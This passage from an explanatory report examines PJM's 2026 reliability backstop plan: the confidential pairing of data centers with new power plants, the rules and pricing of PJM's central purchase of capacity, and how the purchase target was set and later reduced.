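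Political pressure probably mattered as well. Swett had suggested the week before that PJM might be "too big to function", and the Jefferies analysts saw the new date as a response to her. But PJM also had new information from the industry. The revised *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) reports that PJM received about 450 responses to a survey of potential buyers and sellers, and that most respondents wanted to start matchmaking immediately. This was a reason to start private contracts earlier, but not in itself a reason for PJM to buy at the same time.

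Because the two steps run in parallel, PJM has to set its final target while many private contracts are still under negotiation. Under the April plan, it would have known how much supply those contracts had secured before it bought the rest. PJM reduced the risk of buying too much by basing the target on the shortage in the 2028/2029 auction instead of the growth in large loads by 2029, and by subtracting new supply already under contract.

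The revision also gave developers an extra year to bring plants online, until June 1, 2032, so that PJM could choose slower projects if faster ones could not meet the target. It replaced the choice of 2 to 15 years of support with a fixed period from 2028/2029 to 2042/2043. Late plants don't get the missed years back, so one that opens on June 1, 2032, would receive only 11 years of support. This gives developers a reason to finish early, but it leaves those with the slowest projects fewer years to recover their costs.

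PJM's members preferred a different plan, in which buyers would have signed up for new capacity voluntarily. The proposal, from a coalition of members, won more than two thirds of the members' weighted vote. The board rejected the plan in July because it doubted that enough buyers would sign up to cover the shortage. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), dated July 27, cites the second auction in a row to fall short, the retirement of about 15 gigawatts of plants since 2022, and the roughly 70 gigawatts of demand that new large loads could add by 2038.

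PJM set out the final version in *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) and filed it with FERC on July 31. The dates in the last column no longer apply because FERC suspended the purchase. PJM now hopes to start in March 2027, the month it originally planned.

| Part of the plan | April 10, 2026 | May 27, 2026 | July 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | Matchmaking from September 2026 to March 2027, then PJM's own purchase | In parallel: matchmaking from June, PJM's purchase from September | In parallel: first matches in August, offers to PJM from September 30 to October 21 |
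| Initial target | About 15 gigawatts | The shortage in the coming 2028/2029 auction | About 6.8 gigawatts, the shortage in that auction |
| Contract period | 2 to 15 years, chosen by the seller | Fixed period of 15 years, 2028/2029 to 2042/2043 | Unchanged from May |
| Latest starting date | June 1, 2031 | June 1, 2032 | Unchanged from May |
| Who receives PJM's bill | Electric distributors | Load-serving entities | Load-serving entities |

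## How are data centers paired with new power plants?

In the matchmaking process, PJM and Charles River Associates collect details of planned data centers and planned power plants, identify possible matches, and introduce the companies, which don't have to sign a contract.

Data center companies and power plant owners can also sign contracts without PJM's help, and some already do. PJM has an online board where companies can advertise capacity, but few use it. PJM says this is because the board is public and companies have to find each other on their own.

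In February 2026 comments published by PJM (2026), the American Clean Power Association, which represents renewable energy and storage companies, asked for a "transparent matching or bulletin-board framework" linking verified demand with plants already waiting to connect. PJM chose confidential matching instead, which protects companies' business plans but makes the results hard for outsiders to judge.

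| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Request for information, a survey of possible buyers and sellers | April 17 to May 6, 2026 |
| Request for proposals, the application to take part | June 9 to July 21, 2026 |
| First matches | Expected in late August 2026 |
| Negotiation and further rounds of matching | Six to nine months, until about spring 2027 |

### What buyers and sellers wanted

PJM (2026) issued the request for information to learn how much demand and supply might take part, where and when the projects would start, and what each side needed from a contract. Answers were voluntary and not binding. Companies could skip questions or give ranges instead of exact figures.

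PJM received 456 submissions from 119 organizations. Of these, 47 described large loads and 397 described supply projects. The other 12 came from 11 utilities in seven states. PJM (2026) published these results on May 27:

| | Large loads | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 21 | 87 |
| Projects | 47 | 397 |
| Average size | About 850 MW | About 350 MW |
| Median size | About 300 MW | About 200 MW |
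| Ready to engage immediately | 91% | 72% |
| Contract of 15 years or more | 21% | 32% |
| Contract of 10 to 15 years | 21% | 33% |
| Contract of 5 to 10 years | 3% | 16% |
| Contract of less than 5 years | – | 5% |
| Flexible on length | 55% | 13% |

In the survey, large loads gave the contract length they preferred, and suppliers gave the minimum they would accept. Their answers suggest that length will not be the main obstacle. About two thirds of the supply projects needed at least ten years, and nearly all the large loads either wanted contracts that long or were flexible. But a company that answered "flexible" made no commitment, and may still refuse a 15-year contract once it sees the price.

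The large loads add up to about 40 gigawatts, nearly six times the 6.8 gigawatts PJM set out to buy in July. A few very large campuses account for much of the total, so the average load is far above the median. Suppliers proposed about 136 gigawatts of maximum output.

Much of that supply was years away, and most developers aimed to open in the early 2030s. Only 7% of the projects had all their permits and another 3% were under construction, about 40 projects in total. Developers were still working on permits for 58%, and 11% were only concepts. Another 9% were already operating, and PJM would count those only if their owners added capacity.

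Developers often say that they need customers more than anything else. Glen Thomas, who heads a group of PJM power producers, wrote in June that many projects had already cleared PJM's connection process but that developers needed contracts with data centers (*In PJM, power developers are ready to build*, 2026). His members would profit from such contracts, but the survey gives him some support, since developers of nearly three quarters of the supply projects were ready to start at once. However, most of them still lack permits, which they would need even with a contract.

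Utilities were less prepared. They supported the idea in principle but said they lacked the rates, a way to recover their costs and the regulatory approvals to take part. They expected to need at least 6 to 12 months, and some expected longer. Where a utility has to sign the contract on a data center's behalf, the matchmaking process could end before the utility is ready.

### What each side has to submit

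Charles River Associates issued the request for proposals on June 9, and companies had until noon on July 21 to reply. Anyone who wanted a match had to apply, including companies that had answered the spring survey. Developers, plant owners, data center companies, utilities and large industrial customers could take part. PJM accepts only new supply resources, including batteries and companies that pay customers to cut their electricity use.

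The table combines the main items from the request for proposals, which PJM (2026) published, with those in an earlier presentation by the consultancy.

| | Large load | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Location | PJM zone and local electric distributor | PJM zone |
| Size | Requested load and contribution to peak demand | Maximum output, and whether several customers may share it |
| Timing | Earliest and latest acceptable start of supply, and the date when the site will reach full demand | Earliest opening date, place in PJM's connection queue and progress of its studies |
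| Commercial terms | Shortest and longest acceptable contract, and preferred type of contract | The same |
| Credit | Credit rating and available guarantees | Guarantees it requires from a buyer, and progress in raising money |
| Other preferences | Acceptable technologies | Possible expansion |

Projects can't enter the pool without the mandatory items. Other items are "strongly recommended", and omitting them lowers a project's score and may reduce its matches. The detail helps Charles River Associates separate serious projects from vague ones. For example, a supplier must give its queue number, which lets the firm check how far PJM has studied the plant's connection to the grid.

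Applying does not commit anyone to a deal. Charles River Associates may publish combined figures without company names, but it can share only contact details with potential partners.

### How the consultant looks for a match

PJM's May presentation (2026) divides the pairing process into three stages. In the first, Charles River Associates discards pairs that could not work because of location, timing or minimum size. For example, it would probably reject pairing a data center that needs all its power in 2028 with a plant that cannot open until 2032, even if the two companies agreed on everything else.

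Charles River Associates gives priority to matches between projects in the same PJM zone or close to each other on the grid, but in later rounds it may ignore location if a data center wants only accredited capacity. Location matters less for accredited capacity because PJM counts it toward a requirement for the whole region. A company that also wants the plant's electricity has to consider whether power lines can carry it to the site.

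In the second stage, Charles River Associates scores the remaining pairs on size, credit and commercial terms. The score is meant to reflect how likely the two companies are to sign a contract. The consultant also weighs facts that are harder to score, such as the risks of a particular project.

A customer's credit matters because of how developers pay for power plants. A developer typically sets up a separate company that owns only the plant and borrows most of the money for it. If the plant's customer stops paying, the lender can claim only the plant and its income. In comments on the backstop that PJM (2026) collected in the spring, one participant argued that many private buyers would not satisfy lenders because they had no public credit rating. This would be less of a problem for PJM's own purchase, because PJM would collect the money from load-serving entities across the region.

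A buyer with a weak or missing credit rating may still get a deal if its parent company guarantees the payments, or if the buyer provides cash or a letter of credit from a bank. These guarantees cost money, so a large technology company can usually get a long contract more easily than a small data center developer that has not yet signed its own tenants.

In the third stage, Charles River Associates refines the list using preferences such as technology and how far along each project is. It then gives each large load a shortlist of suppliers, passes on contact details and helps arrange a first meeting.

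The consultant compares all possible pairs at once instead of taking applicants in turn. If the same 47 large loads and 397 supply projects had applied in July, there would have been 18,659 pairs to consider. If applicants were taken in turn, their order could affect who gets a plant. Suppose one data center could use either of two plants, and a second could use only the better one. If the first data center chose before the second, it might take the better plant and leave the second with nothing. Comparing all the pairs together would show that both could get a plant.

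Charles River Associates aims to maximize the megawatts that end up in signed contracts. This makes sense if the purpose is to get plants built, but it favors buyers with strong credit and projects that are already well advanced. Data center developers with weak finances may get the fewest introductions, even though they may need them most.

### Why one data center may need several suppliers

Data centers and new power projects rarely match in size. The median large load in the survey needed 300 megawatts, and the median supply project had a maximum output of 200. Even if that supply project were an efficient gas plant, PJM would count only about 156 of its megawatts as accredited capacity. A data center would therefore often need at least two suppliers, an arrangement PJM calls a many-to-one contract.

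An 850-megawatt campus, the average size in the survey, shows how this could work. The example is hypothetical and uses PJM's ratings and reserve target for 2028/2029. If the campus used all 850 megawatts at the time of peak demand, it would need roughly this much accredited capacity:

850 MW × 0.9401 = 799 MW

A 700-megawatt gas plant could supply most of it, and 300 megawatts of four-hour batteries could add some of the rest:

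700 MW × 0.78 = 546 MW

300 MW × 0.59 = 177 MW

The campus could get the remaining 76 accredited megawatts from a company that pays other customers to cut their power use in a shortage. The batteries and demand reductions might be ready before the gas plant, in which case the campus could start with part of its load and add the rest when the plant opens.

The opposite arrangement, one-to-many, helps when a plant is too large for any one customer. A 1,000-megawatt gas plant provides 780 accredited megawatts, while a 300-megawatt data center needs about 282. The plant could supply two such data centers and most of what a third needs. Its developer would not depend on a single customer, and each data center could pay for a share of a large plant instead of all of a small one.

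PJM believes these combinations are the main thing it can add to the existing market. Two companies can find each other without a broker, but this is much harder for four or five companies that are each keeping their plans secret. Larger deals are also harder to close because if one company pulls out, the others can be left with too much or too little capacity.

### Private negotiation and rematching

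After the introductions, the companies negotiate on their own, without a standard contract from PJM or Charles River Associates. PJM argues that companies will make more deals if they can write their own terms.

No standard contract could suit every data center company and power supplier. A data center company may want to buy electricity as well as capacity, for instance, while a battery owner may want to sell only capacity and keep the profits from trading electricity. The companies also have to decide who pays if the plant opens late, if the data center never reaches its planned size, or if PJM lowers the plant's accreditation rating.

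Writing each contract without a model takes time, however, and lenders have to study each one separately. A model contract that companies were free to change might have saved some of that work. Large technology companies employ lawyers who specialize in power contracts, so the lack of a model is probably a greater burden for smaller buyers.

If talks fail, the unmatched megawatts go back into the pool, and Charles River Associates looks for new partners in the next round. A plant that sells half its capacity in the first round can also offer the other half in the second.

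Developers may also take part in PJM's own purchase. Under PJM's June proposal, an offer to PJM is binding, so a developer may not withdraw it to sign with a data center instead. Developers that PJM does not select can return to the matchmaking process.

They have not had to make this choice yet because PJM delayed its purchase after FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). If the purchase starts in March 2027, the first companies to be matched will have had about six months to negotiate. The delay therefore makes the process close to the April plan, in which most of the private talks came first.

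### No signed contracts have become public

PJM does not appear to have published how many companies applied by July 21 or how many matches Charles River Associates made in August. No company seems to have announced a match or a signed contract from the process by the start of December 2026.

PSEG Power, which owns nuclear plants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, is one of the few participants to have spoken publicly. Ralph LaRossa, the head of its parent company, told investors on August 4 that it had made several supply proposals in New Jersey and other parts of PJM. He gave no details because PJM's plans and demand forecast were still changing, according to Utility Dive's *PSEG offers data center supply proposals in PJM’s bilateral contracting process* (2026). That day, PJM cut its demand forecast for northern Illinois by 1.3 gigawatts for 2031 and 3.3 gigawatts for 2034 because the local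 utility expected fewer data centers.

PSEG Power was also talking to customers about its existing nuclear plants. A contract for their current output could benefit both sides, but it would add no new capacity to the region. An announcement that a data center has signed with a power plant in PJM does not necessarily mean that the matchmaking process has worked, because the contract may not cover new supply or the companies may have found each other on their own.

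Utility Dive also reported in August that the first deals could be announced that month. Apparently none were, which is a disappointing but weak sign. The matches are confidential, companies often settle the financing before announcing a contract, and the process could continue into spring 2027. Three months is a short time to negotiate a contract that may last 15 years, and some buyers may be waiting for PJM's final rules on large loads, as the board had predicted.

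### What a signed contract changes

Latitude Media's *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin* reports that PJM plans to apply a policy called "connect and manage" from 2027. Under this policy, a data center is among the first to lose power in a shortage unless it has enough new supply under contract.

According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*, a data center's load-serving entity can cite new supply under contract elsewhere in PJM, so the power plant does not have to be next to the data center. A company can choose a data center site for its fiber-optic connections and land, and a power plant site for its gas pipeline and willing local government.

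A contract can fix the price of both electricity and capacity for many years, while PJM's own purchase covers only capacity. Signing one does not by itself speed up PJM's connection studies for the plant, but some plants that data centers sponsor may qualify for the separate fast track that PJM's board announced in January.

For PJM, each contract can reduce the amount it has to buy. If the 850-megawatt campus in the example signed for all 799 accredited megawatts, PJM could subtract them from its July target:

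6,831 MW − 799 MW = 6,032 MW

Without this step, PJM might buy capacity for a data center that had already paid for its own. The contract would also lower the share of the purchase that PJM assigns to the campus's area, so other customers there would benefit.

PJM does not subtract every contract. Its June proposal sets several conditions:

- The data center must have a signed service agreement with its utility and expect to start using power in the 2028/2029 delivery year.
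- The supply contract must be final, and the supply must be new.
- The companies must show PJM the contract before it sets the final target.
- An area cannot use more new supply than its own forecast demand to lower the target for other areas.

The companies need not have met through the matchmaking process. PJM also subtracts new supply that a utility intends to build under a state-approved plan, and large loads that commit to cutting their own power use during a shortage.

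The date in the first condition excludes many possible contracts. A data center that plans to open in 2030 could sign a contract with a new gas plant now without reducing PJM's purchase, because the target covers only the shortage for 2028/2029. The contract would still help the region in later years.

The plant can open later than the data center, since PJM counts new supply that starts by June 1, 2032. If the campus opened in 2028 and its gas plant in 2031, PJM would treat the contract as covering the shortage from the start and buy less supply, even though the campus would add to demand for about three years before its main supplier was running.

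PJM's purchase could still shrink without any new contracts. In November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that Jefferies analysts estimated it could fall to as little as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large loads.

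## How would PJM buy the missing supply itself?

In the central procurement, developers would offer PJM new capacity at prices they choose, and PJM would commit to the selected offers through May 2043. PJM filed the rules on July 31, 2026. After FERC suspended the purchase, PJM filed amendments on October 29, mostly about how to divide the costs. According to *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), an article on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines, developers would now submit offers from March 1 to 28, 2027, and PJM would publish the results on May 10.

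Suppose a developer plans a small combined-cycle gas plant with a maximum output of 128 megawatts, or about 100 accredited megawatts at the 78% rating. If work started when PJM announced the results and took 44 months, the plant would be ready around January 2031. Its first full delivery year would be 2031/2032, so PJM's commitment would last 12 years. The developer asks for $400 per megawatt-day.

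### Which plants can take part

PJM kept most of its April rules on what counts as new. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026) explains the filed version to bidders. Under that version, an owner can also rebuild a plant that has not yet closed, if the owner announced its closure by April 10, 2026. A new plant can take over a closing plant's connection rights on the same condition. PJM published its proposal that day, so owners could not announce closures afterward just to qualify.

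PJM also can't count the same capacity twice, so a data center can't use a plant to lower PJM's target while the owner sells that capacity to PJM. If the developer had told PJM that the plant would take part in the July 2026 auction, it must have done so and failed to sell. Without this condition, a developer could have held the plant back, made the shortage larger and then sold the plant's capacity to PJM for 15 years.

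Companies that pay customers to cut their electricity use also need new sites. A factory that has already sold demand reductions to PJM counts only if someone invests in a new generator or battery there.

Every commitment has to run to 2043, even for a company that could deliver in 2028 and wants to commit for only five years. PJM says it requires this because the White House and the governors asked for 15 years of price certainty. In August, the Joint Consumer Advocates, from four states and the District of Columbia, objected to the rule in their *Protest, Motion to Reject, and Alternative Request for the Imposition of Conditions* (2026). They pointed out that PJM accepts private contracts of only five years when it lowers its target, because it considers them long enough to address the shortage.

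PJM has no good answer to that inconsistency. Many plants probably do need long contracts, as the spring survey suggested, but the flexible terms in PJM's April version would have let in those plants as well as sellers that don't need long contracts.

### What the developer has to prove

PJM and Charles River Associates first check whether each project is likely to open on time. They don't award points. An offer passes or fails, and a failed offer drops out regardless of its price. For the gas plant, PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026) asks for the following:

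| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Schedule | A construction schedule that ends by June 1, 2032, backed by PJM's latest connection study or an independent engineer's report |
| Site | Signed leases, purchase agreements, options or easements for the entire site, lasting at least three years |
| Financing | Sources of money, a timetable, and documents showing that lenders or investors are engaged |
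| Permits | A list of every permit with its status, and a plan for those the developer has not yet applied for |
| Equipment | An order schedule for turbines, transformers and other slow items, with signed orders or reservations for anything already on order |
| Experience | A comparable plant that the developer or its contractor completed in the past ten years |
| Gas supply | At minimum, a notice or attestation that the pipeline will have enough capacity |

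Battery projects need similar evidence, except of a gas supply, and their builders must have finished a comparable project within five years. Companies that cut customers' demand must have signed agreements with customers for most of the reduction they offer.

The test is less strict than it may look. The developer needs a credible plan for getting permits but not the permits themselves, which few projects in the spring survey had. PJM told bidders it wanted binding documents instead of letters of intent, yet the draft manual accepts non-binding proposals from lenders. Plants opening in 2030/2031 or later also face a lower standard than earlier ones. For example, they can show an equipment reservation on which they haven't yet paid the deposit.

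A stricter test would exclude more projects that are likely to fail, but it would also exclude the developers a long commitment is most likely to help, those who are waiting for a contract before spending money on turbines and permits.

The October amendments relax two of the rules. Under the July filing, a developer had five days to supply missing documents but could not do so after the deadline for offers, so anyone who applied on the last day had almost no time. PJM now allows this after the deadline. It also applies the site control rules only to projects it is not already studying, presumably because projects under study already have to meet similar rules.

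### Early plants come before cheap ones

PJM ranks the offers that pass by their first delivery year. Price matters only among plants that start in the same year, where the offer with the lowest levelized cost comes first. A levelized cost combines a plant's yearly prices, which may differ, into a single figure:

Levelized cost = present value of (price × accredited megawatts) ÷ present value of accredited megawatts

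PJM calculates present value by discounting later years by 9.5% a year, roughly the return that investors and lenders together expect from a new plant. The gas plant offers the same price and quantity every year, so its levelized cost is $400.

In an example from PJM's August workshop, a small plant's offer price is $91 in the first two years, $100 in the next five and $110 in the last eight. Its accredited capacity falls from 10 megawatts to 9 and then to 8. The levelized cost is about $101, lower than the plain average of the 15 yearly prices, about $104, mainly because the cheaper early years get more weight.

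PJM goes down the ranking and selects offers until it reaches the target. It skips any offer that would push the average levelized cost of the selected offers above a limit, which is $555 per megawatt-day in the real purchase. After each selection, PJM returns to the top of the list and reconsiders the offers it skipped.

PJM illustrated this with a target of 6,800 megawatts and a limit of $100:

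| Step | Offer | First delivery year | Megawatts in that year | Price | Average if selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer 1 | 2028/2029 | 500 | $50 | $50.00 | Selected |
| 2 | Offer 2 | 2028/2029 | 3,000 | $100 | $93.26 | Selected |
| 3 | Offer 3 | 2028/2029 | 400 | $200 | $105.75 | Skipped |
| 4 | Offer 4 | 2029/2030 | 2,000 | $50 | $80.50 | Selected |
| 5 | Offer 3 again | 2028/2029 | 400 | $200 | $90.71 | Selected |
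| 6 | Offer 5 | 2029/2030 | 900 | $90 | $90.63 | Selected |
| 7 | Offer 6 | 2030/2031 | 150 | $300 | $93.02 | Selected, target reached |

Offer 3 costs twice the limit, but PJM accepts it once the cheap Offer 4 has lowered the average. If the target had been 5,800 megawatts, PJM would have stopped after step 5. It would have bought Offer 3 at $200 and left out Offer 5 at $90, because Offer 5 starts a year later.

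PJM puts early plants first because they help soonest with the shortage in 2028/2029. A battery opening in June 2029 would therefore rank above the gas plant, even if the battery's owner asked for $500. Developers can usually build batteries faster than gas plants, and Energy-Storage.news (2026) reported that batteries were expected to have a competitive edge.

The purchase can still leave much of the 2028/2029 shortage in place, because PJM stops buying when the selected plants reach the target in any one delivery year up to 2032/2033. In the example, the plants reach 6,800 megawatts in 2030/2031 but provide only 3,900 in 2028/2029.

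PJM must accept all of an offer or none of it, so the last offer it accepts may push the total somewhat above the target. If too few offers pass the test or fit within the price limit, PJM buys less than the target.

### How the plant earns its $400

PJM's commitment works alongside the yearly auction. The owner has to offer the plant's 100 accredited megawatts at $0 in each later auction, which makes it almost certain that PJM will accept them. The owner still receives the clearing price. If the owner instead asked for $400 in an auction with a cap of $325, the plant would not sell its capacity, and PJM could not count it toward the region's supply.

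The contract for differences then makes up the gap between the clearing price and $400. PJM gave this example for 100 megawatts:

| Per day | Auction price of $300 | Auction price of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Auction revenue | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Contract for differences | $10,000 paid to the owner | $10,000 taken back |
| Owner's total | $40,000 | $40,000 |

In both cases the owner receives $14.6 million a year. The contract protects the owner from low auction prices and the customers who pay for it from high ones.

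The consumer advocates objected that payments would stay as high even if new plants or lower demand ended the shortage. At the 2024/2025 auction price of $28.92 per megawatt-day, the contract would have to add about $371. But a developer would gain little from a contract that guaranteed less whenever prices fell, since fear of falling prices is one reason developers have not built more plants.

If PJM has already held the main auction for the year a plant opens, the owner can still sell in the smaller follow-up auctions that PJM holds before each delivery year, and the contract uses those prices instead. If a plant sells in several auctions for the same year, PJM uses the average price, weighted by the megawatts sold in each.

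The owner bears the risk that PJM will lower the plant's accreditation rating. If the rating fell from 78% to 75%, the plant would count for only 96 megawatts and earn $38,400 a day. A cautious developer might offer fewer megawatts or ask for a higher price. To limit overly optimistic offers, PJM caps them at 120% of the megawatts the plant would count for at the highest rating PJM projects for that type of plant.

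#### Why the contract covers only capacity

The owner still sells the plant's electricity separately and keeps the revenue. PJM considered a contract that also covered electricity and other grid services, and conceded that this might give developers more certainty. It decided against such a contract because it would be more complicated and could weaken the owner's incentive to run the plant when prices are high and the grid needs it.

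That is a sensible reason, but the choice means the developer has to guess what the plant will earn from electricity over 12 years and set the capacity price accordingly. If the guess is too low, customers pay too much for capacity and the owner keeps the extra electricity revenue. If it is too high, lenders may doubt that the plant can repay its debt even with PJM's contract.

### What the $555 limit means

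The limit applies to the average of all selected offers, so an individual seller can ask for more. PJM could accept 1,000 megawatts at $700 if it also accepted 1,000 megawatts at $400 for the same years, because the average would be $550.

PJM changed this rule several times. In May, it planned to set a maximum price at two standard deviations above the average offer. In June, it proposed rejecting any offer above $555. In July, the board applied the $555 limit to the average offer rather than to each one, to give sellers more flexibility while still limiting the total cost.

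The figure comes from the highest point of the demand curve for the 2028/2029 auction, without the price cap. PJM simulated that auction without the cap and got almost the same price, $554.72, because supply was too low to bring the price down from the top of the curve.

The consumer advocates argued that a price meant for a single year of scarcity is too high for a commitment of up to 15 years. A long commitment reduces the seller's risk and makes borrowing easier, so the seller should accept a lower price. They also noted that the demand curve depends on the cost of one type of gas plant, while PJM might buy upgrades, batteries or demand reductions with different costs.

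PJM's first argument, that customers should not pay more for a long commitment than for a single year, is persuasive. But it only shows that a limit of $555 is not too low, and the limit could still be too high. That matters less if competition keeps offers well below the limit.

#### The total cost

If PJM bought the full shortage at the highest average price it allows, the cost would be:

6,831.3 MW × $555 × 365 = $1.38 billion a year

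$1.38 billion × 15 = $20.8 billion

The yearly amount is about 8% of the $16.4 billion cost of the 2028/2029 auction. Some of it would reach the new plants through the yearly auctions. At an auction price of $325, the auction would provide about $0.81 billion, and the contracts for differences would add the rest:

6,831.3 MW × ($555 − $325) × 365 = $0.57 billion a year

PJM would collect the $0.57 billion through the new backstop charge. The other $0.81 billion is also a cost to customers, who would not be paying for these plants if PJM remained short of supply. If the auction price rose to $555, the backstop charge would fall to zero. Above that price, the plants' owners would pay money back.

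The total will probably be far below $20.8 billion. That figure assumes every plant opens in June 2028, and PJM pays nothing for the years before a plant opens. If they all opened in June 2032, the total would be about $15.2 billion. The target may also shrink considerably before the purchase, and each 1,000 megawatts that PJM removes from it would save about $203 million a year at $555 per megawatt-day.

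However, the total could exceed $20.8 billion. Levelized cost gives less weight to later years, so sellers whose prices rise over time could receive more than $555 on average in actual dollars.

### What happens if the plant is late

If the gas plant isn't running by June 2031, the owner receives nothing under the contract and has to pay a shortfall charge of 20% of the agreed price:

0.2 × $400 × 100 MW = $8,000 a day, or $2.92 million a year

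After three years, PJM would cancel the commitment, and the charge would stop. By then the owner would have paid $8.76 million. The developer has to provide this full amount as collateral with its offer, in cash or as a letter of credit from a bank with a high credit rating. If PJM does not select the plant, it returns the collateral within five business days. Otherwise it holds the collateral until the plant has opened and a further one-year review is over.

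The owner could lose more by selling the missing capacity in a yearly auction. At an auction price of $300, PJM would pay the owner $30,000 a day for the 100 megawatts and charge a $36,000 daily penalty for not delivering them. With the $8,000 shortfall charge, the owner would lose $14,000 a day. If the owner warns PJM by the December 1 before the main auction, PJM keeps the plant out of that auction and the owner avoids the auction penalty.

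PJM does not impose the shortfall charge if the plant is ready and only the grid upgrades it needs are late. The owner has to prove this by generating test power and asking for temporary permission to deliver capacity.

The owner of a late plant also loses the income from the missed years. For the gas plant, that loss is $14.6 million a year, five times the shortfall charge. A developer who has spent heavily on construction therefore has a strong reason to finish.

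A developer who has barely started has less to lose by quitting. The $8.76 million in charges is 5% of the roughly $175 million the contract would pay over 12 years. If turbine prices rose sharply, abandoning the plant might be cheaper than building it at a loss. Larger collateral would discourage this, but it would also keep out smaller developers. Sellers of the full 6,831 megawatts would already need to provide about $830 million in collateral at a price of $555 per megawatt-day.

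The consumer advocates showed how canceled plants could raise the average price. If PJM bought 5,000 megawatts at an average of $555 per megawatt per day, and 1,000 of those megawatts, priced at $400, were never built, the other 4,000 would cost an average of $593.75. Customers' total bill would still fall, from about $2.78 million to $2.38 million a day, because they would be paying for less capacity. The greater harm would be to reliability, since PJM has no plan for a second purchase to replace the missing plants.

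### Can sellers push up the price?

PJM would pay each seller its own asking price. The yearly auction pays every seller the same clearing price, so a seller can ask for its true cost and still receive more if the clearing price is higher. In the earlier example with plants offered at $50, $120 and $300, paying each owner its asking price would cut the daily cost from $36,000 to $18,800.

But the owners would change their offers. The owner of the $50 plant would try to guess the highest price PJM would accept, and might ask for $290. PJM acknowledged in its filing that sellers would be "more likely to offer the expected clearing price" than their own cost.

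PJM chose this method because the offers are too different for a single price to make sense. They have different starting dates, contract lengths and year-by-year accredited quantities. PJM also argued that a single price is most useful in a recurring market, where developers can use it to decide what to build next, and this is meant to be a one-time purchase.

The yearly auction has rules that stop large owners from raising the price, but PJM does not plan to use them here. It offers several reasons:

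- A high offer from one seller does not raise what the others receive, so an owner of many plants gains less by holding one back.
- Taking part is voluntary, and a seller who faced a strict price limit could simply stay away.
- Developers described 397 supply projects in the spring survey, which suggests plenty of competition.

The consumer advocates replied that only about 80 of those projects could be running by 2028/2029. The earliest supply may come mainly from reopened plants, upgrades and demand reductions, some of which could cost far less than $555.

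The ranking makes this problem worse. An owner who could reopen a plant in 2028 for $250 might ask for $550, and the offer would still rank above those from all plants opening later. Only offers from other early sellers could rank above it. If those sellers couldn't meet the target alone, PJM would probably accept the offer. Competition should work better among plants opening in the early 2030s, when most of the developers in the survey expected to be ready.

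PJM could have reviewed the costs behind unusually high early offers without setting a single price for everyone. It argued that such reviews would be difficult because the offers might all be similar. That similarity would suggest that the offers may reveal little about the sellers' costs.

The market monitor proposed a different auction, which it summarized in IMM (2026). PJM would buy new supply for all expected data center demand not covered by a 15-year private contract. The monitor wanted market forces to decide as much as possible. In February, it had criticized one option in PJM's first working paper as "an extreme form of central planning" because PJM would have chosen the technology, location and contract length (IMM, 2026). In the version PJM filed, sellers choose the technology and location, but PJM still sets the contract length and gives priority to early plants.

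### Plants can be anywhere in the region

PJM considers location in its yearly auction but would not in this purchase. It could therefore choose a plant in northern Illinois over a slightly more expensive one in Virginia, even if Virginia needed the capacity more.

For the yearly auction, PJM estimates how much power each area can import in one future year. PJM said it has no such estimates for 15 years ahead. It relies instead on its connection studies, which check that a new plant can deliver its power to the grid, and on its regular planning of new power lines.

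The consumer advocates found this hard to accept because PJM already divides the cost of the purchase by area, based on where it expects large loads to grow. They warned that customers might have to pay for additional power lines, or for more expensive local electricity when existing lines are full. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, also wanted FERC to make PJM consider location, according to Energy-Storage.news.

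PJM can know where demand will grow without knowing how much power the lines will carry in 2040, so its explanation is reasonable up to a point. But it could still have used its estimates for the next few years to choose between plants with similar dates and prices. PJM itself warned that if the new plants are in the wrong places, large loads in areas with too little local supply may face a higher risk of losing power.

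## Where did the 15 gigawatt figure come from, and why has it shrunk?

PJM has calculated its target in two ways. In April 2026 it estimated that demand from large loads would grow by 14.9 gigawatts by 2029. In May it switched to using the shortage in the 2028/2029 auction, which turned out to be 6.831 gigawatts. PJM plans to recalculate that shortage in spring 2027, and the target could then fall much further because utilities have lowered their forecasts for data centers.

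### The April target: three years of growth

For the April target, PJM took its latest demand forecast and compared two summers:

Large-load demand in 2029 − large-load demand in 2026 = 14.9 GW

PJM left out utilities that supply their own capacity because they would not take part in the purchase. It stopped at 2029 because it considered its large-load forecasts for later years less certain.

PJM then planned to divide the total among areas and let the electric distributors set the final amounts. If large loads in one area were forecast to grow from 1,000 to 2,500 megawatts, the initial target there would be 1,500 megawatts. The distributor could lower it to 1,000 if one data center had a contract for 400 megawatts of new supply and another agreed to cut its use by 100 megawatts in a shortage. The distributor could also raise the target to cover data centers missing from PJM's forecast or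 growth among its other customers.

This method fits the idea that new demand should come with new supply. But it leaves out the region's existing supply, the plants developers are building, and the plants about to close.

### The July target: the shortage in one auction

Suppose a region has 100 gigawatts of capacity and needs 95. Data centers will add 15 gigawatts to that need, and developers are already building 3 gigawatts of new plants. PJM's April method would give a target of 15 gigawatts. But the region would need 110 gigawatts and have 103, so it would be short by only 7.

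The April figure of 14.9 gigawatts and the July auction result of 6.8 gigawatts measure different things, so the drop does not mean that PJM expected half as many data centers. The July figure accounts for supply that the April figure ignored, and it leaves out growth after 2028/2029. It is also in accredited capacity and includes reserves, while the April figure was a change in demand.

The switch also reduced the risk of buying too much while private negotiations were still under way.

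PJM knows the supply behind the July figure fairly well because sellers have committed their capacity, but the demand is a forecast made more than two years before the delivery year. The target also covers a single year, although the plants PJM selects can open as late as 2032.

### What PJM subtracts

PJM lowers the target to account for new supply that someone else is already paying for and demand that will come off the grid during a shortage. The example below is hypothetical and uses PJM's 2028/2029 ratings. It assumes the contract and both projects meet PJM's conditions.

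| | Calculation | Accredited megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage in the auction | – | 6,831 |
| Private contract covering an 850-megawatt data center campus | 850 × 0.9401 | −799 |
| New 500-megawatt gas plant in a utility's state-approved plan | 500 × 0.78 | −390 |
| 300-megawatt data center that agrees to stop drawing power in a shortage | 300 × 0.9401 | −282 |
| Remaining target | – | 5,360 |

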